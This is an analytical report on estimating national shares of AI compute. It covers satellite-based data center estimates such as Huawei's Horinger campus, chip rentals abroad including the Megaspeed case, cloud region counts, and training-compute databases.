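Epoch AI's forecasts are less reliable than its measurements. In *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, Epoch AI forecast that Colossus 2 would pass 1 gigawatt of total power in February 2026. Its later timeline shows the site with only 490 megawatts of IT power in April, so the forecast was at least two months too early.

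### Which countries have the largest sites

*US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the database had more than 60 sites operating or under construction. They represented about 12 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 27% of the world's deployed compute. Three of the top 60 sites were Chinese.

These figures imply a world total of about 44 million H100-equivalents. If the total had grown 2.6-fold a year from 20 million at the end of 2025, it would have reached only about 35 million by then. Either the total has grown faster or the 12 million includes some capacity that wasn't running yet.

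The database's coverage had risen to 44% by September and was 46% on December 3, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Most of the rise since July must come from adding sites to the database, so it is a poor measure of how fast data centers are being built.

The largest sites are American. For *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) searched China's main data center hubs and found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed Huawei's Horinger campus: Huawei's site in Wuhu and one that the data center company VNET built in Ulanqab. The table compares two of the Chinese sites with the five largest in Epoch AI's database.

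| Site | Owner of the chips | Country | H100-equivalents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colossus 2 | SpaceX | United States | 1,112,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | United States | 1,019,000 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | United States | 818,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | United States | 769,000 |
| Pryor (North) | Google | United States | 637,000 |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | Possibly ByteDance | China | 123,000 |
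| Huawei Horinger | Huawei | China | 81,000 |

If Wuhu is about as large as the other two Chinese sites, the three have roughly 300,000 H100-equivalents. That is 2.5% of the 12 million tracked in July, but customs records imply that China has about 10% of the world's compute. Chinese chips are evidently spread over more and smaller buildings, and Epoch AI mostly adds the largest sites first.

It uses a lower size threshold outside the United States to balance the database. But American permits are easier to find, so coverage still differs between countries, as it did for the list of GPU clusters.

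### Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia

The Horinger campus, near the city of Hohhot, is an example of how the method works in a country where permits and company filings are scarce. It has three zones: West, South and North. Builders demolished villages to make room for it and began clearing land in October 2023. Huawei's documents describe servers designed for training and running large models.

All three zones have nearly identical three-story buildings, but counting them all would have greatly overstated the site's AI compute. In the images, cooling towers and chillers crowd the roofs in the South zone, while one building in the North zone has three towers and a few small chillers, and its neighbor has no visible cooling. Modern AI servers tend to use more than ten times as much power in the same space as typical servers, and so need much more cooling. Cottier and Bye therefore excluded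 the North zone, leaving two apparently complete buildings in the South and two in the West.

They then looked for signs that the buildings were running. One image shows what looks like condensed water vapor above a cooling tower. In another, several fans have colored "ghosts" because satellite cameras record each color at a slightly different moment, so a turning blade appears in a different place in each. Parked cars were another sign at one building. The table gives the dates and sizes from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026).

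| Building | Running from | Site's IT power | Site's H100-equivalents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (West) | June 2025 | 42 MW | 19,000 |
| 4 (South) | May 2026 | 87 MW | 41,000 |
| 5 (South) | August 2026 | 170 MW | 81,000 |
| 2 (West) | December 2026 (estimate) | 216 MW | 104,000 |
| 6 (South) | February 2028 (estimate) | 351 MW | 141,000 |

The calculation for the site as it stood in November 2026 goes as follows:

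1. The cooling model gives 286 megawatts of IT power for the four complete buildings.
2. About 76% of the server racks in the wider Horinger New Area are reportedly occupied. Applying that rate to Huawei's buildings leaves about 216 megawatts.
3. Building 2 wasn't running yet. Without it, the site has 170 megawatts.
4. Cottier and Bye assume that each building contains the chips that Huawei was selling four months before it opened. This gives 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 of the older 910Bs.
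5. They rate a 910C at 0.76 H100-equivalents, which makes the total about 81,000.

The 90% interval is 36,000 to 141,000. The occupancy rate is one of the weaker inputs because it describes the whole district. If Huawei had filled every rack, the estimate would be about 107,000. The 910C's rating is slightly higher in Epoch AI's sales data, at 0.81, which would raise the result by about 6%.

Cottier and Bye also checked the chip count against Huawei's sales. Huawei had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026, so Horinger would have received about 11% of them. That is plausible for one of the company's main sites.

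Colossus 2 has 1.112 million H100-equivalents, about 14 times as many as Horinger, which gives the 7% figure. Most of the gap comes from Colossus 2 having 5.6 times as much IT power. The rest comes from its Nvidia chips, which are more efficient and provide about 2.5 times as much rated compute per megawatt. Even the top of Horinger's interval is 13% of Colossus 2's total.

Going by the customs shares of 72% and 10%, China has about 14% as much compute as the United States. The 7% figure doesn't give the national ratio because Colossus 2 is the largest site in the world.

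Horinger isn't likely to catch up soon. Building 6 would raise its power by more than 60% but its compute by only about a third. Epoch AI expects the building to hold Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT, which has a lower rated speed than the 910C. Epoch AI also mentions an unconfirmed report that the campus could grow to 50 buildings.

The same arithmetic can help judge bigger Chinese claims. In July 2026, *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) relayed a report that Z.ai, a Chinese AI developer, had finished a 1-gigawatt site containing only Chinese chips and had switched on part of it. Filling the site with 910Cs would take roughly 450,000 chips, half of all that Huawei had sold by March. James also writes that Z.ai runs multiple clusters of 10,000 chips. If those are 910Cs, Z.ai would need more than ten such clusters to match Horinger. The site may well exist, but most of its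 capacity probably has no chips yet.

### What the images miss

The largest gap in these measurements is small sites. Epoch AI says that the many data centers below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of compute, and few of them make the news. Some large sites are also hard to measure. The cooling model doesn't cover Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside, although one building can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips.

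Sites that mix AI with ordinary computing cause a different error. At Horinger, the two kinds of building were easy to tell apart by their roofs. But if a company puts AI servers on one floor and ordinary storage on the next, an image shows only their combined cooling.

Satellite images don't show which chips a data center contains. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates that the site's 221 megawatts support 123,000 H100-equivalents, assuming the chips are Ascend 910Cs, and describes ByteDance only as a possible owner. If the chips were Nvidia Blackwells, the same power would support about 260,000 H100-equivalents. Analysts can't rule this out for Chinese sites, because smugglers seem to have brought many Blackwells into the country.

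Idle capacity is also hard to see, because moving fans show that a building is running but not how many of its racks contain servers. Average power use is typically 60% to 80% of a site's capacity, partly because chips are sometimes idle. An analyst who estimates the number of chips from average electricity use without adjusting for this will get too low a number.

Satellite images also go out of date quickly. The latest high-resolution image in Epoch AI's August entry for Colossus 2 is from June 23, 2026, and the latest for Horinger is from August 20. The record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A site growing that fast would have about 70% more compute in early December than it had on June 23.

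### National electricity use

Every chip needs power, so the electricity available to a country's data centers puts a high ceiling on its AI compute. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) counted data centers building by building for SemiAnalysis and put capacity at 56 gigawatts in the United States at the end of 2026 and over 24 gigawatts in China.

If all 24 gigawatts powered AI servers, China would have about 11 million H100-equivalents at Horinger's ratio of compute to power, or about 28 million at Colossus 2's. Its official count in September 2026 was equivalent to 2.6 million. The upper limit for the United States, at Colossus 2's ratio, is about 66 million. Growth of 2.6-fold a year implies a world stock of 48 million in early December, and a 72% share of that would give the United States about 35 million.

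The ceilings are loose mainly because most data centers were built for websites, storage and business software. According to a US Department of Energy figure cited in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* (2026), data centers already used 4.4% of American electricity in 2023, before companies had installed most of today's AI chips. National figures rarely separate AI from other uses.

Estimates of data center power also disagree. The *Global Data Center Report (2026)*, from the industry body IDCA, puts data center consumption at 29.2 gigawatts in the United States and 8.5 gigawatts in China, or 43% and 13% of the world total. These figures are averages, while SemiAnalysis counts capacity. But if Chinese data centers drew 60% to 80% of the 24 gigawatts of capacity that SemiAnalysis counts, they would use 14 to 19 gigawatts, still around twice IDCA's figure.

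IDCA's figure for China looks too low. At Horinger's ratio, the official 2.6 million H100-equivalents would need 5.5 gigawatts of IT power. Adding 30% for cooling and assuming 70% average use gives an average draw of about 5 gigawatts, well over half of IDCA's figure for all the country's data centers combined. Everlyn and colleagues write that published estimates of China's data center capacity differ 15-fold, so a ceiling on compute based on the lowest estimate could be below what China has.

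## Chips used from another country

Customs records and satellite images can show which country a chip is in, and company accounts can show who owns it, but none of these sources shows who uses it. If a developer in Beijing rents chips in Malaysia from a Singaporean cloud company, Chinese statistics don't include those chips.

Such rentals were legal for years. US export controls largely barred Nvidia from selling its best chips to China, but until recently they did not fully cover the overseas data centers and cloud services that Chinese firms used, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026). Chinese firms can also rent chips directly from clouds inside the United States, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Because those chips never leave the country, estimates based on customs records count them as American.

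ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese users rent about 1 million H100-equivalents abroad, which is more than Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute. Adding these to the 1.82 million that ChinaTalk estimates are in China raises the country's share of the world's compute from 9% to 14%.

Analysts can't count on finding these users through network traffic. Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data to build AI models on Nvidia chips there.

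### Evidence of who uses a chip

Most estimates of use rely on contracts, company filings, leaked records or developers' spending. A contract is easiest to interpret if it gives the number and type of chips. For example, Rallies' *ByteDance Orders 36,000 Nvidia B200 Chips; VCI Global Launches GPU Treasury* reports that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, will deploy about 500 Blackwell systems in Malaysia through a company called Aolani Cloud. At 72 chips per system, that is 36,000 B200s, or 91,000 H100-equivalents, compared with about 81,000 H100-equivalents at Huawei's whole Horinger campus in November 2026.

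Introl's *Remote Access Security Act* mentions smaller deals, including one in which the Chinese company INF Tech rented 2,300 Blackwells (about 5,800 H100-equivalents) through an Indonesian data center. It puts Tencent's rentals at $1.2 billion.

An analyst needs a rental price to turn a sum like Tencent's into compute. CoreWeave's figures give a rough one. Its fleet grew from about 250,000 GPUs to 781,000 H100-equivalents during 2025, an average of about 515,000 if each of the original 250,000 counts as one H100. It earned $5.1 billion that year, so customers paid about $9,900 per H100-equivalent, or $1.13 an hour. At that price, $1.2 billion would rent 121,000 H100-equivalents for one year or 40,000 for three. Press reports often give a contract's value without its length, so estimates based on them can be wrong by a factor of three or more.

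The price is also uncertain. Customers who sign long contracts usually pay less than those who rent by the hour, and a new chip provides more compute per dollar than an old one. A developer's total spending may also include payments for storage, ordinary processors and staff.

### Epoch AI's database of users

Epoch AI published a separate database of AI chip users in July 2026. According to its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), the database gives year-end estimates, in H100-equivalents, of how much compute each leading AI developer uses for research, training and inference. It supplements Epoch AI's databases of chip sales, chip owners and data centers.

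The difference between owning and using compute comes down to rental in both directions:

compute used = compute owned + compute rented from others − compute rented to others

OpenAI owned almost no compute at the end of 2025, so it rented nearly all the compute it used. Google owned around 5 million H100-equivalents but rented some of them to Anthropic and its cloud customers, so its own developers used fewer. Each rented chip adds to one company's used compute and subtracts the same amount from another's, so if an analyst covered every company in the world, total used compute would equal total owned compute.

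Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's compute, which comes to 2 to 3 million H100-equivalents. Renting that much for a year at CoreWeave's implied price would cost $20 to $30 billion. An analyst can compare this with what a developer reports spending on compute, though a very large customer with a long contract probably pays a lower price.

Analysts can't estimate national shares from the leading developers alone, because banks, universities, game studios and thousands of small companies also rent AI chips. Nobody publishes a list of these renters. Counting only the leading developers would overstate the share of the countries where those developers are headquartered.

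It is also unclear what counts as use when a model's developer and the company running it are in different countries. The commentary *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) argues that American infrastructure helps Chinese models spread. If an American company downloads a Chinese model and runs it on rented American chips, the American company is the user by the definition above. An analyst interested in the reach of Chinese AI might count those chips differently, but the chips don't add to the compute that Chinese developers can train on.

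### How much could Chinese companies rent?

Without a list of customers, an analyst can still estimate how many chips were available for Chinese companies to rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* does this by subtraction:

1. The world's companies bought about 20 million H100-equivalents from 2022 through the end of 2025.
2. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that don't provide cloud services leaves about 16 million.
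3. Subtracting the compute that cloud companies have set aside for the leading American AI developers leaves about 9 million.

The third step includes data centers that opened as late as May 2026. This is reasonable because chips in a building that opened that spring had usually left Nvidia months earlier, and so are counted in the 20 million.

The 9 million is a loose upper bound, since Chinese companies would have used over half of the world's AI compute if they had rented all of it. ChinaTalk's estimate of 1 million implies that they rented about 11% of what was available. That would require many cloud companies to have rented to Chinese customers, which is plausible because renting was legal and Chinese developers couldn't buy the same chips at home.

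In *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China* (2026), the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, compared the compute that the United States and China can use. It projects that at the end of 2026 the five largest American developers will have access to ten times as much compute as the five largest Chinese ones. The projected ratio for all compute used nationwide is about 8 to 1.

The first ratio is higher because American compute is more concentrated. If both ratios are right, the top five American developers' share of their country's compute is 25% larger than the top five Chinese developers' share of theirs, for example 60% against 48%.

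The other estimates allow a rough check on the 8 to 1 ratio. Suppose the world has 50 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 and American users have 75% of them, or 37.5 million. At 8 to 1, Chinese users would have about 4.7 million. China's official count of compute inside the country was 2.6 million in September and growing by about 0.4 million a quarter, so it would be about 3 million by the end of the year. The other 1.7 million would have to come from rentals abroad. Without those rentals, the ratio would be about 12 to 1.

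ByteDance's Malaysian deal provides about 5% of that 1.7 million, so China would need nearly twenty deals of that size to reach the total. The projected ratio is therefore sensitive to compute that analysts mostly cannot trace to particular contracts. If rentals had stayed at ChinaTalk's 1 million, the ratio would be about 9 to 1.

### The Megaspeed case

Analysts know much more about the customers of one cloud company, Megaspeed, because Reuters obtained its internal records. Alice Huang founded the Singaporean neocloud in 2023, and it became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026).

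From its founding through November 2025, Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips, or about 136,000 GPUs, according to Malaysian and Indonesian customs data cited by Thairath Online. More than half were Blackwells. If half were Blackwells and the rest were as fast as an H100, the chips would equal about 240,000 H100s, or 1.2% of the world total at the end of 2025. In its smuggling model, Epoch AI treats about 50,000 of the chips as missing, which leaves about 86,000 in Megaspeed's data centers.

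In December 2026, Reuters reported on 110 internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, worth a total of $13.3 billion. This total is a poor guide to the number of chips because, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’*, it includes deposits, amendments and overlapping deals. At the average import price of about $34,000 per chip, it would buy about 390,000 GPUs, nearly three times the number in the customs data.

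The individual orders are more useful. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) lists the largest purchases that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, made from Aivres Systems, a Californian server maker. The number of GPUs per unit in the table is inferred from the prices.

| Order | Total price | Price per unit | GPUs per unit | GPUs | H100-equivalents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
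| 249 GB300 modules | $804 million | $3.2 million | 72 | 17,900 | 45,400 |
| 3,450 H100 servers | $843 million | $244,000 | 8 | 27,600 | 27,600 |
| 3,066 H200 servers | $746 million | $243,000 | 8 | 24,500 | 24,500 |
| Total | $2.4 billion | | | 70,000 | 97,500 |

The GB300 "modules" cost $3.2 million each, so they must be full racks, which hold 72 Blackwell GPUs. That is $45,000 per GPU, close to Epoch AI's estimated price of $43,000. If a module were a single unit with two GPUs, each GPU would have cost $1.6 million. If Aivres delivered everything, these orders account for about half of the GPUs in the customs data.

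The records also include Megaspeed's deals with Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singaporean subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. One is a $1.1 billion agreement for 44,820 petaflops of computing capacity, due by the end of February 2026. A petaflop is 10^15 operations per second. The published figure is given without a number format, so it could mean 45,000 H100-equivalents if measured in 16-bit or 23,000 if measured in 8-bit.

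Alibaba's agreement was almost certainly for the 249 racks that Speedmatrix ordered from Aivres. A B300 has a rated 16-bit speed of 2.5 petaflops, so a rack of 72 has 180 petaflops and 249 racks have exactly 44,820. A second agreement, for $445 million, covers 2,248 computing modules, the same number as in one of Speedmatrix's orders for H200 servers.

Together, these two matches link about 36,000 GPUs, or 63,000 H100-equivalents, to a Chinese-owned customer. This is good evidence of whom Megaspeed bought the chips for, but it doesn't prove who used them, because Reuters could not establish which deals went through or who the end users were.

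Adding up the contracts could overstate the number of GPUs rented, as two larger entries show. In March 2025, Megaspeed recorded refundable deposits from Apex of $2.12 billion for 615 modules and $1.52 billion for 440 Blackwell systems. Both work out to about $3.45 million per unit, so these are probably also racks of 72 GPUs, or about 76,000 GPUs in all. With the 36,000 above, Alibaba alone would have rented 112,000 GPUs, more than the 86,000 that Megaspeed seems to have had on site. But both deposits were made under amendments to the same agreement, so they may cover some of the same machines, and some of the hardware may never have arrived.

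### Which country gets Megaspeed's chips

Each rule for assigning chips to countries gives a different answer.

| Rule | Result for the 136,000 GPUs |
| --- | --- |
| Gross imports | All in Malaysia and Indonesia |
| Location | About 86,000 in Malaysia and Indonesia, and about 50,000 unknown |
| Headquarters of the owner | All Singaporean, unless Megaspeed sold some |
| Headquarters of Nvidia's direct customer | American for up to 70,000 that Aivres supplied, unknown for the rest |
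| Use | Probably Chinese for at least 36,000, unknown for the rest |

The fourth row follows from the way Nvidia now reports revenue. If Aivres bought the GPUs directly from Nvidia, Nvidia's revenue table lists the sale as American, even though the servers went to Malaysia. An analyst who used that table to calculate the American share would therefore count chips that Alibaba probably rents in Southeast Asia.

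Megaspeed's chips add 1.2 percentage points to China's share if China uses all of them, and nothing if they are all counted as Southeast Asian. Epoch AI estimates that the 50,000 missing chips are equivalent to about 110,000 H100s, or about half a percentage point of share.

The missing chips may not have gone to China. Some could have been in storage while builders finished a data center. Customs data can also count a chip twice if a company moves it from Malaysia to Indonesia, and Megaspeed did move hardware between its own units on paper, under an internal agreement for 200 H200 servers. On the other hand, the two countries' customs data leave out Megaspeed's chips in Thailand, where it planned to install 85 racks of GB200s, or about 6,100 more GPUs, in Bangkok.

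Megaspeed's data center leases provide another check. One Malaysian agreement from May 2025 covers 96 megawatts for seven years. If that is IT power, it would support about 42,000 B300s at 2,280 watts each. All 136,000 GPUs would need about 250 megawatts. Megaspeed had other leases, but the published records give their prices and not their power, so this check can't show whether it had enough power capacity for everything it imported.

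Other evidence makes diversion more likely. According to Free Malaysia Today, Bloomberg reported that two Chinese firms had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center linked to Alice Huang. According to Stanciuc, the New York Times traced nearly 400 Nvidia servers to firms tied to her. If each held eight GPUs, those servers would contain about 3,200 GPUs, only 6% of the missing chips.

Megaspeed denies that its chips reached China, according to Croucher's *Nvidia's China saga shows why America should sprint on AI* (2026). The company has said that it complies with all applicable laws, including US export controls, and that Alice Huang left in August 2025. It has also announced an audit of its restricted GPUs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. An Nvidia spokesperson said that the company had found no evidence of diversion and that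 Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders, according to Crypto News Navigator's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*. Reuters found nothing in the records about hardware reaching China.

AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade ministry is checking with customs whether Speedmatrix re-exported any chips. The audit and the Malaysian inquiry could each provide a count of the missing chips to replace an estimate.

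The United States put Megaspeed and Apex on its trade blacklist on November 23, 2026. Alibaba disputes the decision and says Apex never diverted chips in violation of US rules. By early December the data center company DayOne had cut ties with Speedmatrix, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026).

The compute a country uses can therefore change much faster than the compute it hosts or owns. If Alibaba loses access to Megaspeed's chips, China's share by use falls at once, even though the chips stay in the same buildings. New US rules require licenses for some overseas data centers that provide a lot of compute to Chinese firms, AsiaOne reports, so 2025 estimates of Chinese rentals may already be out of date.

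A bill that the US House of Representatives passed in January 2026 would treat remote access to chips as an export. Cloud companies would have to verify who their customers and end users are, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Regulators would have much better data on chip use than analysts have now, though they might not publish it.

### American chips in other countries

American companies also keep chips abroad. The gap between the ownership and customs estimates for the end of 2025 implies that they had at least 2.2 million H100-equivalents in other countries, about twice as many as ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies rented.

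The users of these chips vary by region. In Europe, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have long rented capacity to local customers from data centers in countries such as Ireland and Germany.

The Emirati company G42 is building the Gulf's largest project, the Stargate UAE data center in Abu Dhabi, and OpenAI and Oracle plan to operate it. Counted by location, the chips will be Emirati, but much of the work run on them may be American.

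In Asia, Malaysia has attracted both American and Chinese users. According to Introl's *Malaysia's $15B AI revolution powers Southeast Asia's digital future*, Microsoft committed $2.2 billion to the country, including three data centers, and Oracle committed $6.5 billion to a cloud region that would support up to 131,072 Blackwell GPUs. That many GPUs would equal about 330,000 H100-equivalents, but Oracle's $6.5 billion wouldn't pay for them. At Epoch AI's price of $37,000 per B200, plus 38% for complete servers, the hardware would cost about $6.7 billion, not counting buildings. The GPU figure is better read as the largest cluster that Oracle's design allows.

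Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, argues for strengthening American leadership through more partnerships of this kind. If the US government encourages American companies to build abroad, America's share of the world's compute will fall when measured by location but stay the same when measured by ownership.

### Counting cloud regions

Researchers can study some of this without estimating chip numbers. Cloud companies group their data centers into regions, which customers see as single locations, and publish which chips they rent out in each. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu of the University of Oxford (2025) used this information to sort regions by host country, by the provider's nationality and by the chip maker's nationality.

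A cloud region that Microsoft runs in Malaysia with Nvidia chips, for example, is Malaysian by territory and American by provider and chip maker. Malaysian courts and inspectors have power over the building, while the US government has power over Microsoft and can restrict Nvidia's exports to Malaysia. An Alibaba region in Singapore with Nvidia chips would involve Singapore, China and the United States.

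The Oxford researchers found AI chips for rent in only about 30 countries. American or Chinese providers ran most of the cloud regions outside the US and China. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, has done a similar count of public cloud regions.

The main weakness of these counts is that every region counts as one, whatever its size. Suppose a country has one region with 100,000 B200s and its neighbor has four regions with 1,000 A100s each. The first country has about 200 times as much compute as its neighbor but only a quarter as many regions. Counting regions can show that a country has some AI chips, or that it depends entirely on foreign providers, but the totals don't measure shares of compute.

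Region counts also cover only part of the world's chips. SpaceX doesn't list Colossus 2 as a public cloud region, and neoclouds such as Megaspeed may rent a whole data center to one customer without advertising it. If only 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold through 2025 were available to rent, public cloud regions held at most 45% of the world's AI compute. Listed chips may also be sold out, so a region that appears to have many could have none left for a new customer.

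## National shares from databases of training runs

Some databases list AI models and estimate the training compute of each one, meaning the total number of calculations used to train it. Analysts add up these estimates by the developers' countries to get national shares. These databases cover work that chips have done, which lists of clusters, data centers and cloud regions don't show.

These shares measure a narrow version of used compute, because a training run counts toward the developer's country wherever the chips are. If ByteDance trains a model on rented chips in Malaysia, the run counts toward China's share. Training compute is measured in FLOP, a number of operations, while FLOP/s is a speed. An H100 running at its full 16-bit speed for a day performs about 8.5 × 10^19 FLOP.

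### Which models the database includes

Most of these shares come from Epoch AI's database of AI models, which goes back to 1950 and had 3,731 entries in November 2026. To be included, a model must have reliable documentation, learn from data, and not be purely theoretical, according to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*.

Analysts often use only the 1,128 models that Epoch AI marks as notable. A model qualifies if it has more than 5,000 citations or a million monthly users, performs best at some task, or is historically important. It also qualifies if it cost more than $1 million to train and at least 1% as much as the most expensive model so far. Epoch AI found that Chinese models were historically less likely to count as notable, so it uses the full database when it compares China with other countries.

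The database gives a country for 98% of its models but a training compute figure for only 38%, according to Epoch AI's *Records*. These gaps matter because some of the largest models have no compute figure.

### Two ways to estimate a run

If developers publish a model's training compute, Epoch AI uses their figure. Otherwise it mainly uses two methods, which Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes. The first starts from the hardware:

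training compute = chips × seconds of training × rated speed of one chip × utilization

Utilization is the fraction of the rated speed that the chips achieve. It is typically 30% to 50% in large training runs, because chips spend time waiting for memory and for one another.

The second method starts from the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers that make up a model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words that it reads. To process one token, the model does about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six operations per parameter for each token.

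Meta published enough about Llama 2 70B, a language model from July 2023, for Epoch AI to use both methods.

| Method | Calculation | Training compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hardware | 1,720,320 hours on A100 chips × 3,600 seconds × 312 trillion FLOP/s × 40% | 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Model | 6 × 70 billion parameters × 2 trillion tokens | 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP |

The results differ by 9%. They would match if the chips had run at about 43% of their rated speed instead of the assumed 40%. Epoch AI prefers the second method when it has the information, because it doesn't require guessing utilization. According to the table *Compute-intensive models*, the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B, a later Meta model, the same as the figure in Meta's paper.

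The formula needs a correction for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. If a model uses an eighth of its parameters for each token, counting all of them overstates its training compute eightfold.

When a developer publishes neither its hardware nor its model's size, Epoch AI estimates the model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating scores to compute, using models whose training compute is known, and finds the compute that matches the new model's score. It then takes the median across benchmarks. When Epoch AI tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

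The method overestimated the compute of all three Chinese models named in the test: DeepSeek-V2 by a factor of 4.6, Qwen2.5-72B by 1.9 and Qwen2 by 1.1. Three models are a small sample, but this is what one would expect if Chinese developers got better scores from less compute. In that case, estimates based on benchmarks overstate China's share.

Epoch AI labels each compute estimate in its database by how uncertain it is. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 of the true value, "Likely" within a factor of 10 and "Speculative" within a factor of 31. Epoch AI labels GPT-4 "Speculative" because the estimate depends on secondhand reports of OpenAI's hardware and training time.

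### Which country gets a run

Epoch AI records the country of each organization that developed a model, but analysts who use the data count joint projects differently. If two American universities and a Chinese company together train a model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, an analyst could credit the full amount to both countries, split it equally between them, or divide it equally among the three organizations, which would give the United States 2 × 10^24 FLOP and China 1 × 10^24 FLOP.

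If American and Chinese developers built a model together, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* would count one model for each country, as would Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019*. Epoch AI's 2025 comparison of Chinese runs with all others would count the whole run as Chinese, because it assigned a model to China if at least one of its developers had its headquarters there.

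Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* charts national shares of training compute, dividing each joint run equally among the countries involved. The United States and China would each get 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, because the two American universities count as one country. This keeps the shares from adding up to more than 100%, but it ignores which partner supplied the chips.

Poleg adds up the training compute of the notable models published in each year, leaving out models without a compute estimate or a country. In data through August 7, 2026, the United States and China account for nearly all of the total.

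Epoch AI's list of models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, which ends in mid-2025, contains 33 models, 25 of them with compute figures. Eighteen of the 25 came from American developers and used about 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP, or 90% of the 25 models' total. Four Chinese models account for 7%. Two models from Mistral in France and one from Aramco in Saudi Arabia account for the remaining 3%.

These shares differ from Poleg's because they combine several years and leave out smaller runs. The compute threshold probably lowers China's share, since it excludes models such as Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, which was trained with 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

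The shares also depend on how analysts treat Google, whose AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, has its head office in London. If an analyst split the two Gemini models that have compute figures equally between the United States and the United Kingdom, the American share would fall from 90% to 87%.

Counting models without weighting them by compute gives a very different result. Stanford HAI counts 95 notable models in 2025, including 50 American and 30 Chinese ones, which would give China a 32% share.

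A simple sum can also count the same compute more than once, because Epoch AI's figure for a model includes the compute used to train any earlier model it builds on. Suppose a company trains a base model with 10^25 FLOP, then releases two models built directly on it that each add 10^24 FLOP. The three entries add up to 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP, but the company used only 1.2 × 10^25. To avoid this, Epoch AI removed separately fine-tuned models from its comparison of Chinese and other runs. Poleg doesn't mention removing them.

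### How one run changes the shares

The largest run on Epoch AI's list, for xAI's Grok-3, used about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, or 37% of the compute of all 25 models. The table shows how the national shares change if an analyst leaves out Grok-3, or if the list is missing an undisclosed run.

| Runs included | United States | China | Others | US total ÷ Chinese total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The 25 with figures | 90% | 7% | 3% | 13 |
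| Without Grok-3 | 84% | 11% | 5% | 8 |
| With one more American run of 10^27 FLOP | 94% | 4% | 2% | 25 |
| With one more Chinese run of 10^26 FLOP | 83% | 14% | 3% | 6 |

A single missing run can therefore halve or double China's share. For comparison, the customs estimates of 72% for the United States and 10% for China imply that the United States hosts about seven times as much compute.

An undisclosed American run of 10^27 FLOP is plausible. As of September 2026, the largest run known to Epoch AI was Grok 4, from 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. But Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. On that trend, the largest run a year after Grok 4 would have used about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

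Part of the explanation may be that developers stopped making their biggest runs bigger. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that companies use a lot of compute on experiments to find better training methods before committing to large runs. But secrecy must explain much of it. Stanford HAI found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish the parameter counts, training data sizes or training times of several of their most compute-intensive models, and concluded that the comparison between American and Chinese models in recent years "cannot be fully substantiated".

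The eight models without compute figures on Epoch AI's list all came from OpenAI or Google. A chart that includes only models with figures, such as Poleg's, would leave out these eight American models but none of the list's Chinese models. If each of the eight had used as much compute as GPT-4.5 (6.4 × 10^25 FLOP), including them would raise the American share from 90% to 93%.

For its 2025 comparison with China, Epoch AI used benchmark scores to estimate the training compute of 11 models whose developers hadn't disclosed it, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It considered these estimates too speculative to add to its database, so totals calculated from copies downloaded at that time omit all 11 models.

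Analysts often can't use hardware to fill the gaps, because developers don't always disclose it. *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) covers the 4,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The documentation for more than 40% of them gave no sign of which chips the developers used for training. Epoch AI lists the hardware for only 38% of the closed models among its notable entries.

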